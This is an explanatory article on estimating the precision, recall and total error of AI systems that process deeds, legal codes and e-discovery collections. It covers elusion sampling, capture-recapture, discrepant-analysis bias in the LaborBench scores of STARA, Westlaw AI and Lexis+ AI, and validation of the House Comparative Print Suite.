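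The method catches overstatement well but often misses understatement. If the AI recorded a $2 million sale as $2,000, the deed would have less than a 1% chance of selection, because that chance depends on the recorded figure. GAO recommends the method mainly for detecting overstatement, when the total error is likely to be small and no item can be wrong by more than its recorded amount. A county worried about missing zeros would need weights from another source, such as tax assessments.

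Weights can be something other than dollars. Someone auditing an AI's list of federal crimes could weight each provision by its maximum prison sentence. The sample would then estimate the share of the total weight that belongs to incorrect provisions, rather than the share of provisions. The auditor would need a weight for every item before drawing the sample.

An AI's predictions can also guide the selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who doesn't know whether to trust an AI system's predictions of how wrong each transaction is. The auditor can sample transactions with larger predicted errors more often, then divide each result by its chance of selection. If a transaction had ten times the usual chance, its error counts for a tenth as much. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even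 if the predictions are wrong. Good predictions shorten the audit, and the paper's method learns to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the actual errors.

Weighted results need careful statistics. Errors in elections and financial accounts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make some standard approximations very inaccurate, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). A sample that happens to miss the few large errors looks accurate and consistent, so the calculated interval is too narrow. The PCAOB has auditors individually examine items in which a single error could be intolerable and sample only the others.

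### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes people only need to decide whether to use a batch, and do not need its error rate. Manufacturers do this with acceptance sampling, in which inspectors test a random sample and then accept or reject the whole lot. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Inspectors could not test every bullet because none would be left to ship, but testing none risked failures in battle. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

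A simple sampling plan specifies how many items to test and how many defects to allow. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses the example of a plan that tests 52 items and allows up to 3 defects. A plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve gives the chance that a batch passes at each true defect rate. The example plan rarely rejects good work, but it reliably stops only very bad work. A batch of deeds with 1.5% errors would pass 99% of the time, one with 5% errors 74% of the time, and one with 10% errors 22% of the time.

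Requiring 60 correct items out of 60, as in PCAOB's example, has the opposite fault. A batch with 5% errors would pass only about 5% of the time, but a batch with 1.5% errors would fail 60% of the time. To pass the better batch 95% of the time and the worse one only 5% of the time, the clerk would have to check about 260 deeds and allow up to 7 mistakes.

This approach suits work that arrives in batches, such as a day's scans. A county that rejects a batch can correct the AI's instructions, run the batch again and check a fresh sample. It can't keep drawing new samples from the same output until one passes, because under the 60-item rule a batch with 5% errors would have about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

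### Looking at the results more than once

People also give themselves extra tries without noticing. The clerk might plan to check 400 deeds, look at the results after every 20, and stop as soon as the upper end of the interval falls below 3%. Each interval would be fine by itself, but the clerk stopped because the results looked good, and they may have looked good partly by luck.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of results from an AI agent and recalculated a 95% interval after every result, up to 3,000. The ordinary interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to be valid at every recalculation, did so in 99.5%.

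Shekhar and colleagues build such intervals from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets, item by item, that the true rate is different. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can rule out a rate once the gambler betting against it has $20, and the remaining rates form the 95% interval. Because the one-in-20 limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the auditor can check the interval at any time and stop once it is narrow enough.

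The always-valid intervals that Ameur and colleagues tested were wider on average than ordinary intervals at the final look, so a clerk who can choose the sample size in advance and calculate the interval once should use an ordinary one. The wider interval is worth having when an AI processes new deeds every week and someone is watching the error rate.

Neither kind is valid if the system changes halfway through. If someone rewrites the AI's instructions after the first 200 checks, the 400 results come from two different systems, and the clerk needs a new sample from the new output.

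### Errors that a sample won't reveal

A random sample misses most rare errors. Suppose 100 deeds in the million contain a disastrous mistake, such as a price wrong by a factor of a thousand. A random sample of 400 would have only about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. Weighting the sample toward deeds that look important helps if the disastrous mistakes are in those deeds. Otherwise, the county has to search for the mistakes directly, for instance by listing every price far outside the normal range for its street. This search can't produce an error rate, but the aim here is to find the mistakes.

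A sample also can't reveal mistakes that the checker fails to recognize, such as an old abbreviation for a date that the clerk and the AI both misread. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it would make a procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item.

Checkers can also mark correct items wrong, and this matters more than one might expect when errors are rare. In Choi and colleagues' formula, the share of items that a checker marks wrong is the share of real errors they catch times the true error rate, plus the share of correct items they wrongly fault times the true accuracy. Suppose the clerk catches two thirds of the real mistakes and wrongly faults 1% of the correct deeds. With a true error rate of 1.5%, the measured rate would be 0.667 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 98.5%, or about 2%. That is close to the true rate, even though half of the reported mistakes would be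 false alarms and the clerk would miss a third of the real ones. A second look at the few deeds marked wrong would remove most of the false alarms with little work, but the estimate would then fall to about 1%, about as far below the true rate as 2% was above it.

Lastly, the total can be wrong even if every entry is right. Suppose the county adds up the AI's entries to find how many properties changed hands each year. People sometimes record a deed again to correct a misspelled name, and each new copy adds a sale that never happened. If 3% of the deeds are such copies, the archive's total includes 30,000 false sales. The clerk would find nothing wrong with them, because the date and price on each copy match what the AI recorded. To catch this, someone would have to test the total, for example by counting one year's sales in a small district by hand and comparing that count with the AI's.

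## How can anyone estimate what the AI missed?

The items an AI missed are among those it set aside, which nobody plans to read. Checking the flagged items more carefully doesn't reveal how many it missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their argument compares two archives with identical flagged items, where everything the AI set aside is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged items sees the same thing in both, so no calculation based on those items can put a useful limit on the number missed.

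High precision and low recall often occur together. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on program files with known security flaws. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, raised almost no false alarms. It found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. The model is old now, but checking for false alarms would not reveal the same weakness in a newer one.

### Sampling what the AI set aside

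Lawyers estimate omissions with an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents the AI did not flag. Suppose an AI reads 910,000 documents and flags 10,000 of them. Lawyers read all 10,000 and confirm that 8,000 are relevant. They then draw 1,500 of the other 900,000 at random and find 3 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%, so the AI missed an estimated 1,800 relevant documents. Its estimated recall is 82%, because it found 8,000 of about 9,800 relevant documents.

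The lawyers read 1,500 documents, but the estimate is based on only the three relevant ones they found, so the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 370 to 5,250. Over that interval, recall ranges from 96% (8,000/8,370) down to 60% (8,000/13,250).

The interval is so wide because only about 1% of the collection is relevant. A sample of the discards therefore contains very few relevant documents, and each one represents 600 in the full set of discards. Finding a fourth relevant document would have lowered estimated recall from 82% to 77%. The lawyers' mistakes matter just as much, because if they wrongly mark one irrelevant document in 500 as relevant, they will count about three relevant documents in a sample that contains none.

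The next table shows the effect of prevalence alone. In each row the AI has 80% recall and no false alarms, and the lawyers check 1,500 discarded documents.

| Prevalence | Elusion rate | Relevant documents in the sample | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 3 | 58% to 95% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 33 | 74% to 85% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 250 | 78% to 82% |

Low prevalence also makes the elusion rate look reassuring. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives an exact relationship for errors in AI answers that nobody reviews, and it applies equally to discarded documents:

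elusion rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

An AI that flagged nothing would have zero recall, but its elusion rate would equal the prevalence, which in the lawyers' collection is 1.1% and sounds like a good result. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reports a real case from a reanalysis of a test of language models that screened articles for medical reviews. One small model rejected all 4,496 articles, including the 172 relevant ones, yet its accuracy was 96% and its elusion rate was only 3.8%.

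Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a sample with 385 relevant documents. Lawyers often mistake 385 for the size of the whole sample. If 1.1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers need to read about 36,000 documents drawn from the whole collection to find that many.

Their own example is a collection of 500,000 documents, about 2% of them relevant. The reviewers check 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, which gives an estimated recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. This interval somewhat understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents as known, when it is an estimate from an earlier sample with its own margin of error.

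### Whether an elusion sample is enough

The lawyers in the example read every flagged document and made no mistakes, but reviewers in real lawsuits make many, which has led to a dispute over elusion samples. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, argues against relying on these samples alone in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists.

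In his invented example, reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, while the software sets aside another 4 million that nobody reads. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that 10% of the accepted documents are irrelevant and 40% of the rejected ones are relevant. The reviewers found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, so actual recall is 37%.

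Forrest's reviewers throw out 57% of the relevant documents they see. The loss in the Redgrave study was 36%, but the review team's elusion sample revealed none of it. Forrest also cites a 2024 comparison, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, in which estimates based on elusion alone were 16 to 36 percentage points too high in five instances.

In two large US cases, one over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and the other over insulin prices, judges rejected plans to validate a review with an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. The judge in the insulin case was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". But another court refused to order a party to produce any elusion figures.

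*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity, whose software produces the kind of estimate that Forrest criticizes. The five still consider elusion samples useful, particularly when a system discards most of a collection. But they warn that an elusion rate of 3% doesn't mean 97% recall, and they recommend a random sample of the whole collection for a final check. So the two sides largely agree on the statistics but disagree about how much checking a party should have to pay for.

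Much newly feasible work has no intermediate human review, so it is enough to sample the items that were selected and the items that were discarded. The discarded items must include any that an earlier step removed. If a keyword search keeps half of the relevant documents and the AI then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. Sampling only the documents that the AI read and rejected would leave out most of the relevant documents that were lost.

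### What a sample can guarantee

When a sample contains few relevant items, common approximations for recall can give intervals that are wrong too often. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead calculate exact limits. In their worked example, a system reads 100,000 sentences, flags 30,000 and discards 70,000. Checkers read 300 of the discarded sentences and find none relevant, so the system missed at most 853. They read 500 of the flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, so it correctly flagged at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85%. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so this lower limit on recall holds with 95% confidence.

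The guarantee is fragile. If just one of the 300 discarded sentences had been relevant, the limit on omissions would rise to 1,287 and the guaranteed recall would fall to 79%. The guarantee also holds only if the checkers are always right and nobody has used their answers to adjust the system.

Guaranteeing high recall takes many checks when the discard pile is large. To show that the AI with 8,000 correct finds has at least 95% recall, the lawyers would have to rule out more than about 420 omissions among 900,000 documents. That takes about 6,400 random checks, all of which must turn up irrelevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how far a better method could reduce this number. Any valid method that reliably approves a pile with no omissions would still need about 2,000 checks on average, unless it assumed something about where omissions are likely to be.

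Checking many searches together can take less work than checking each one separately. *SemReuse* (2026), which reuses the results of earlier AI searches of a database, samples separately from each group of rows that it assumes to match. It then draws a single sample from the pooled remainder, so it doesn't need to bound each group's omissions separately. The combined checks give guarantees for both recall and precision.

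### The STARA surveys

Surani and colleagues at Stanford had to estimate what their system, STARA, missed in three surveys that nobody had ever completed: federal crimes, city commissions in San Francisco, and reports that agencies must send to Congress. STARA splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words and adds the headings and definitions needed to understand each one. A broad keyword filter then picks several thousand candidates, and a language model decides whether each is relevant.

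| Survey | Already on a human list | New | Correct in a sample of 50 | Recall on the human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 48 | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 49 | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 47 | 100% |

The San Francisco survey took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing. The team estimates that a person would need at least 8 hours.

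The researchers couldn't measure precision against the existing lists, because every new discovery would have counted as an error. Instead, they drew 50 results at random from each survey and checked them by hand. For the reports, 48 of the 50 were correct, which gives a precision of 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 99.5%. STARA found 6,814 sections in all, so about 270 of them are probably wrong, but the number could be between about 30 and 930.

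Most of these errors are probably among the new discoveries, since people had already listed the other sections. Only about 39 of the 50 sampled results would have been new. If both errors were among those, as many as one in six of the new sections could be wrong. STARA clearly found thousands of sections that the official list lacks, but a sample of 50 is too small to estimate the number very precisely.

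To estimate recall, Surani and colleagues used the human lists: the House Clerk's list of reports, the think tanks' 2019 count of crimes, and the city's list of commissions. They removed laws that had expired or moved, then checked how many of the remaining entries STARA had found. They also examined every apparent miss and deleted it from the human list if it didn't belong there. It is reasonable not to count a repealed law as a miss. But the team knew that STARA had rejected these entries, and they rechecked only the misses, so the corrections could only raise recall.

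A bigger concern is that STARA's 99.5% recall was measured on items that people had already found. Surani and colleagues say their method doesn't require complete human lists but does assume that people's omissions are uncorrelated with STARA's. They concede in a footnote that this assumption may not hold, because STARA and human researchers both use keyword filters. A later test of STARA on unemployment law also had to use an incomplete human reference.

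### Estimating the total from two lists

If the omissions are uncorrelated, two incomplete lists are enough to estimate the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software inspectors have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects they have missed.

Call the number of items on the human list n₁, the number on the AI's list n₂, the number on both m, and the unknown total N. The AI found a share m/n₁ of the human list. If it is equally good at finding everything else, it also found the same share of the total, so n₂/N = m/n₁. Rearranging gives:

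N = n₁ × n₂ / m

STARA found 99.5% of the 1,449 listed report sections, or about 1,442. It found 6,814 sections in all, so the estimated total is 1,449 × 6,814 / 1,442, or about 6,847, of which STARA missed about 33. The same calculation gives 1,987 crimes, of which STARA missed 4, and 144 commissions, of which it missed none. Taken at face value, these estimates mean the surveys are almost complete.

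The formula gives a reliable estimate only if its assumptions hold. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, names four of them. The population must stay the same between the two lists, every member must be equally easy to find, the lists must be independent, and nobody may misidentify an item.

STARA's false entries violate the last assumption and make the estimate too high. A false entry lengthens the AI's list but can't match anything on a correct human list, so n₂ grows and m doesn't. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, using data from the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a simple text search with a complete index of where one part of the proof uses another. Only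 82% of the search's matches were correct, so the two-list estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.82). When one list is complete and correct, the estimate always equals the true number divided by the other list's precision. With 96% precision, STARA's 6,850 sections would shrink to about 6,570.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and they are harder to correct. Suppose a legal code contains 1,000 crimes, 800 in standard wording and 200 in unusual wording. Two searches each find 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so each finds 740 crimes. Even if chance alone decides which crimes each search finds within a group, 650 will be on both lists. The formula gives 740 × 740 / 650, or about 842 crimes. Since the two lists together contain 830, only 12 seem to be missing, but 170 are. Each search also appears to have 88% recall when measured against the other, but its true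 recall is 74%.

Something similar could easily have happened with federal crimes. The think tanks built their 2019 list by searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA's filter also looks for keywords. If both searches missed some crimes because of their wording, the estimate would still be 1,987, whether there were 5 such crimes or 500, because they don't affect any number in the formula. STARA can run without the filter, but that costs more. Surani and colleagues report that some broad filters save money without reducing recall, but a list built from keyword searches is a poor test of that.

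There are also signs that the listed items were the easy ones. When the team removed most of STARA's special features and gave the model little more than the raw text, precision on crimes fell from 98% to 58%, but recall was still 99%. Surani and colleagues suggest that provisions that look like crimes are easy to spot, and that rejecting lookalikes such as civil penalties is the hard part. They may be right, but recall could also have stayed high because the list contained few crimes that are hard to spot.

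San Francisco provides more direct evidence. Two city employees searched part of the code by hand for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 commissions already on the list and the other found 30, but they found only between 1 and 8 of the 24 possible new ones. The listed commissions were much easier for people to find. If the same is true of STARA, its recall on the lists overstates its recall on everything else.

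The confidence interval does not show whether two lists miss the same items. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on computer logs where the true number of events was known. When the same outages erased records from both logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 events on average. Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of record, the state of the system at the end of each run. With this comparison, an interval that also allowed for records being lost in blocks contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

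So a second list from a different kind of source is better than one from another similar search. For federal crimes, it could come from charges that prosecutors have brought. This list would favor crimes that people commit often, but it wouldn't depend on how Congress worded the statute. A second AI model is a weaker choice, because models often make the same mistakes.

Adding searches doesn't guarantee that the combined list is complete either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of choosing studies for a literature review, some human and some AI. All four rejected the same 209 records, so nobody read those in full. A later run with another model picked out 13 of them. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but 2 should have been read in full.

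An elusion sample avoids the question of independence. The US Code contains roughly 33,000 passages of about 1,000 words each, and STARA discarded about 31,000 of them in its search for crimes. Suppose lawyers read 600 of the discarded passages at random, including passages that the keyword filter removed, and found no crimes. By the rule of three, at most 0.5% of the discarded passages, or about 155, would contain one. STARA's recall would then be at least about 93%. That is lower than 99.8%, but the estimate would cover crimes that nobody had listed before. Reading the sample would take 50 hours at five minutes a passage.

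### When the entries are right and the total is wrong

The first version of the STARA paper reported 2,305 federal criminal provisions, but the correct figure was 1,983. Surani and colleagues had made a mistake when removing duplicates, so some sections appeared more than once.

Neither of their accuracy figures changed. The 50 results they had checked for precision contained no duplicates, and recall doesn't depend on how many times a known crime appears. But the total had been 16% too high, and the number of new crimes, the figure a reader would probably remember, fell from 836 to 514.

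A sample of 50 was unlikely to reveal the problem. If the 322 extra entries were all second copies, the chance of drawing both copies of at least one section was about 14%, and the checker would still have had to notice the match. Sorting the whole list by section number would have exposed every duplicate within minutes.

Corrections also don't always reach every copy of a number. RegLab's *STARA Datasets*, the Stanford group's web page about its lists, gives the correct total of 1,983 crimes but still says this is nearly 800 more than the previous count.

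The result also depends on the unit counted. STARA extended the Clerk's list of reports by 370% when counted by section, but one section can require several reports. The increase is only 90% when reports are counted separately, from the 5,778 the Clerk lists to the 10,954 reporting requirements RegLab counts.

These totals also suggest that STARA may have missed requirements within the sections it found. Surani and colleagues counted a section as found if STARA flagged anything in it, even if it extracted only one of five required reports. If each of the 5,365 new sections contains at least one requirement, at most 5,589 of the 10,954 requirements are in sections that the Clerk already had. The Clerk lists 5,778 reports in those sections, and the gap is probably larger than these figures show, because RegLab notes that many sections contain several requirements. STARA may have stopped too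 early in crowded sections, as the models in *Beyond Single Bugs* did with crowded files, or the Clerk may divide requirements more finely. Comparing the two sets of entries for a few dozen sections would probably show which explanation is right.

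## How do you score a comparison tool when the human reference has gaps?

A fifty-state survey asks the same legal question about every state and puts the answers in a table. If the survey misses Maryland's law and leaves that entry blank, readers will conclude that Maryland has no such law, and some will try to explain why it differs from its neighbors.

Every year, the US Department of Labor compiles a large survey of this kind on unemployment insurance. Teams of federal attorneys spend over six months on it, and the tables fill 200 pages. In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), Hariri and Ho used the tables to build LaborBench, a test for AI systems. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) then used LaborBench to test STARA, the system behind the surveys of federal crimes and reports to Congress, and two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, whose makers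 advertise fifty-state surveys in minutes.

The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while they start a business. An answer counted as correct if it matched the department's tables.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Apparent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
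| STARA, after review | 92% | 94% | 89% | 46 |

An apparent false positive occurs when the tool answers yes and the department's answer is no. Westlaw AI answered yes so often that it missed little, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed most of what it should have found. According to Afane and colleagues, answering yes to everything would be 50% accurate.

### The review behind the 92%

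The table includes its last row because some of the answers counted as STARA's errors were correct. The department listed ten states with self-employment assistance, the program for people starting a business. STARA found nine of them and five more, and when Afane and colleagues looked up the five, each had a relevant law. They then reviewed all 181 apparent false positives and found that 135 were real provisions the attorneys had missed. STARA had misread the law in 44 cases and cited the wrong state in two. Many of the 44 involved expired provisions still printed in the code, and it was unclear from the questions whether those should count.

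The gaps in the department's tables clustered in a few topics, especially the grounds on which a state can waive repayment of benefits paid by mistake. California's entry, for example, listed only financial hardship, though the statute also allows a waiver when the employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, the tables omitted nine provisions across 31 questions.

This is good evidence that the department's survey has gaps, since a skeptic can look up the statutes. But some of the 135 are judgment calls. Missouri's alternative way of calculating eligibility is partly tied to a 2009 federal stimulus law, and Minnesota's program counts as self-employment assistance only because the reviewers considered it equivalent. The reviewers also knew they were checking STARA, which some of them had helped to build, and they don't report asking the department's attorneys why the survey left these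 provisions out.

### Why reviewing only disagreements inflates a score

Even a perfect reviewer would have scored the tool too high. For example, the tool and the human reference might each be wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, with 50 of those errors shared.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 850 | 50 |
| Tool wrong | 50 | 50 |

The tool and the reference agree on 900 of 1,000 answers. Both are right on 850 of these and wrong on the other 50. A reviewer examines the 100 disagreements and finds the tool right on 50 of them. Adding these to the 900 agreements gives the tool a score of 95%. That score counts the 50 shared errors as correct because nobody checked them. The tool's true accuracy is 90%.

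In general, if the reviewer makes no mistakes:

score after review = true accuracy + share of answers that both got wrong

The review can therefore err only by overstating accuracy. The score before review can err in either direction, because errors found only in the reference lower it and errors shared by the tool and the reference raise it. In this example the two effects cancel, so the original 90% was correct and the review made the estimate less accurate.

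Medical laboratories call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They have long used it because new diagnostic tests are often better than the older tests used to judge them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using the revised figures. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test shows that the new one was right on 8 of the 9 disagreements, which raises apparent agreement to 99.5%. But the new test was right on only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests were wrong about 7 of the patients they agreed on, and nobody retested those patients.

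FDA also points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the score, since answers can move from "disagree" to "agree" but never back. A coin flip would have upheld about 90 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives and raised its accuracy from 83% to 88% or 89%. Reading the statutes is much better than flipping a coin, but a worthless review could also have produced a gain more than half as large as the actual nine points.

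Leaving a faulty reference alone isn't a solution either, because its gaps can unfairly lower a tool's score. When *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, counted only the errors that every annotator in one group agreed on, just six sections of text contained any, and an AI checker's precision against that reference was 2%.

### What the LaborBench scores can support

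STARA and the department agreed on about 1,370 answers. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically recheck provisions both had marked as absent, so any answers both got wrong inflate the 92%.

The two-list method can give a rough estimate of how many provisions both STARA and the department missed. STARA found 87% of the provisions in the department's tables. If it also found 87% of those the department missed, its 135 discoveries imply about 155 omissions, of which STARA missed 20. Its true accuracy would then be about 91%. But if STARA found only half of the department's omissions, they both missed 135 provisions, and STARA's true accuracy would be about 84%. Shared omissions are plausible because Afane and colleagues suggest that unusual wording caused the attorneys to miss provisions and STARA's keyword filters to discard some.

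The comparison between STARA and the attorneys is more reliable, because an error they share counts equally against both. On the answers where they disagreed, the department was wrong 135 times. STARA was wrong 46 times when it answered yes and between 69 and about 90 times when it answered no. The paper counts 69 of these misses, but its recall figure implies about 90. That makes 115 to 136 errors for STARA, so the two were about equally accurate on these questions. Some of STARA's misses occurred because it searched only statutes, while the department's tables also include rules that states make by regulation. Work like this usually has no reference performance, so matching a six-month effort by federal attorneys is arguably a more useful result than the 92%.

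Afane and colleagues reviewed the commercial tools much less thoroughly. They checked apparent false positives on three questions and upheld 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI, although an appendix seems to contradict one of the five. Two more questions in the appendices bring the totals to 5 of 13 and 11 of 84. The reviewers had practical reasons to stop there, as Westlaw AI had 596 apparent false positives and its long answers often cited several irrelevant laws. But STARA's 92% comes from a corrected reference, while the commercial tools' 64% and 58% come from the uncorrected one, so the three numbers aren't directly comparable.

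Scoring every tool against a corrected reference wouldn't necessarily raise the other tools' scores. On the three questions, STARA correctly identified seven provisions missing from the department's tables. Lexis+ AI had found three of them, so those answers would change from wrong to right. Its answers on the other four would change from right to wrong, because it had missed the same provisions as the department.

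The ranking still holds. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false positives, so it must have missed at least 38 of the 135 provisions. Even if all 97 were correct, its score would rise to at most about 68%. Westlaw AI would need the reviewers to uphold about 410 of its 596 apparent false positives to reach even STARA's original 83%, but they upheld only 13% of those they checked.

It is harder to say whether the ranking reflects the underlying technology. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the definitions that the other tools received. In one of the paper's two examples, the Westlaw prompt is about a different question, which may just be a mistake in the table. Customers face the same limit, so the score is still relevant to someone deciding whether to buy the product.

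### Reviewing agreements as well

The FDA describes two ways to get an unbiased estimate when a definitive check is too expensive to use on every item. One is to check a random subset of the items. The other is to check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

In the example with 1,000 answers, a reviewer could check all 100 disagreements and 200 of the 900 agreements. Suppose 11 of the 200 are wrong. Each sampled agreement represents 4.5 agreements, so about 50 of the 900 are shared errors, and the estimate falls from 95% to the correct 90%. The 95% interval is fairly wide, from about 86% to 93%, but it includes the correct value.

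A lawyer can check one of STARA's yeses in minutes by looking up its citation. When the tool and the department both answered no, there is no citation, so the lawyer has to search that state's unemployment law for a provision that may not exist, which takes much longer. This is probably why reviewers tend to check only the disagreements. It makes sense to draw most of the agreement sample from these cases, since any provisions that both the tool and the department missed would be there.

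Every tool's errors also need review at the same rate. Afane and colleagues did 181 full reviews for STARA. The same number would have covered 60 randomly chosen apparent false positives from each of the three tools. If the reviewers had upheld 45 of STARA's 60, they would still have known its corrected score to within about 1.5 percentage points (apart from the shared errors), and they would have had comparable estimates for the other two tools.

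The reviewers shouldn't know which tool gave an answer or whether the reference agreed with it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that, in its study of automated ways to score AI agents, two annotators labeled episodes without seeing any automated evaluator's verdict, the model's name or the official answer. The study weighted its estimates. It also kept the original labels after the annotators had settled their differences, so readers can see what changed.

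In legal research, a lawyer who reviews blind, starting from nothing, may miss the same oddly worded provision that the department's attorneys missed. One solution is to pool the citations from all the tools and give the lawyer the combined list for each state, without showing which tool supplied each citation. Every tool is then scored against the corrected answer, whatever its original answer was.

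If there is no money for any of this, the original scores should stay as they are, and the review should be reported separately. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what an investigation of the disagreements found for a test that detects microbes in joint fluid, but doesn't use those findings to recalculate the test's performance. For LaborBench, this would mean reporting 83% agreement with the department and, separately, that the department was wrong in at least 135 places.

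### Consistent answers can be wrong

A buyer without a reference might ask a tool the same question twice. Afane and colleagues tried this with 24 questions about whether states exclude elected officials, National Guard members and people in policymaking positions from unemployment insurance. They asked the questions once as part of a fifty-state survey and once for three states at a time.

Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 questions, both in the full survey and with three states at a time, so it was perfectly consistent but wrong on seven. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its 24 answers, and its correct answers rose from 16 (66%) in the full survey to 20 (83%) with three states at a time.

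When a tool changes its answer to a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers must be wrong, so Lexis+ AI's 12 changes account for 12 wrong answers. Those were all of its errors over the two rounds, 8 in the first and 4 in the second, so its 12 unchanged answers were all right. A lawyer who checked only the changed answers would have caught every error by Lexis+ AI and none by Westlaw AI.

Repeating questions can therefore prove that a tool makes errors, but not that it makes none. If a tool changes a share c of its yes-or-no answers between two rounds, its average error rate over the two is between c/2 and 1 − c/2, which here is 25% to 75%. A tool that never changes an answer (c = 0) could still be wrong on every question. A better test would also ask each question in reverse, for example whether a state covers elected officials as well as whether it excludes them. A tool that tends to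 answer yes to everything would then give contradictory answers.

### The House's Comparative Print Suite

Congress has a comparison tool that people use daily, the Comparative Print Suite, but its published validation doesn't include an accuracy rate. Since 1929, a House rule has required committees to show how the bills they report would change existing law. For a large bill, this could mean weeks of applying thousands of amendments by hand. The tool now does much of this automatically. It translates an instruction such as striking "or" at the end of a subparagraph into a formal command, then applies it to the text of the law. It relies on a hand-built grammar rather than a large language model.

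In *Executing United States Bills into Law*, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) report how their software handled 194,151 amendments from one two-year Congress. It could parse 94.5% of them and completed 69%. About 12% failed because the software couldn't find the cited law, usually due to an incomplete database. Another 11% failed because the law's text didn't match what the amendment referred to, sometimes because of a typo in the bill.

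All these figures measure whether the software ran, not how often the 134,254 completed amendments produced the right text. A parse counts as successful if the grammar produced a command, even if it was the wrong one. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), a June 2020 report to Congress, claimed "a high degree of accuracy" where the database held the relevant law, but gave no number. The office's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) says that by July 2026 more than 400 House staff could use the tool that compares bills with current law. It mentions positive feedback from users but gives no error rate.

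The Suite has one advantage over a fifty-state survey. When it can't carry out an amendment, it notifies the user, who can then do it by hand, whereas a survey tool that fails to find a law usually returns "no".

In a second report under the 2020 title, that October, the Office of the Clerk quotes a committee lawyer who had spent 45 minutes the night before preparing a comparison by hand, and then watched the program do it in 10 seconds. The lawyer had the material for a proper test, two independent versions of the same document, but the report compares only the times.

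Recent committee reports would make a poor reference, because staff now use the Suite to produce them. The updated US Code would be better, because the Office of the Law Revision Counsel uses human judgment to work each new law's amendments into the Code and, as of 2023, did not use the Suite for this. A checker could compare the Suite's text with the Code's and review every difference, along with a random sample of matching passages. The result would apply only to bills that became law, which are probably drafted more carefully than the rest.

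## Can other AI systems do the checking?

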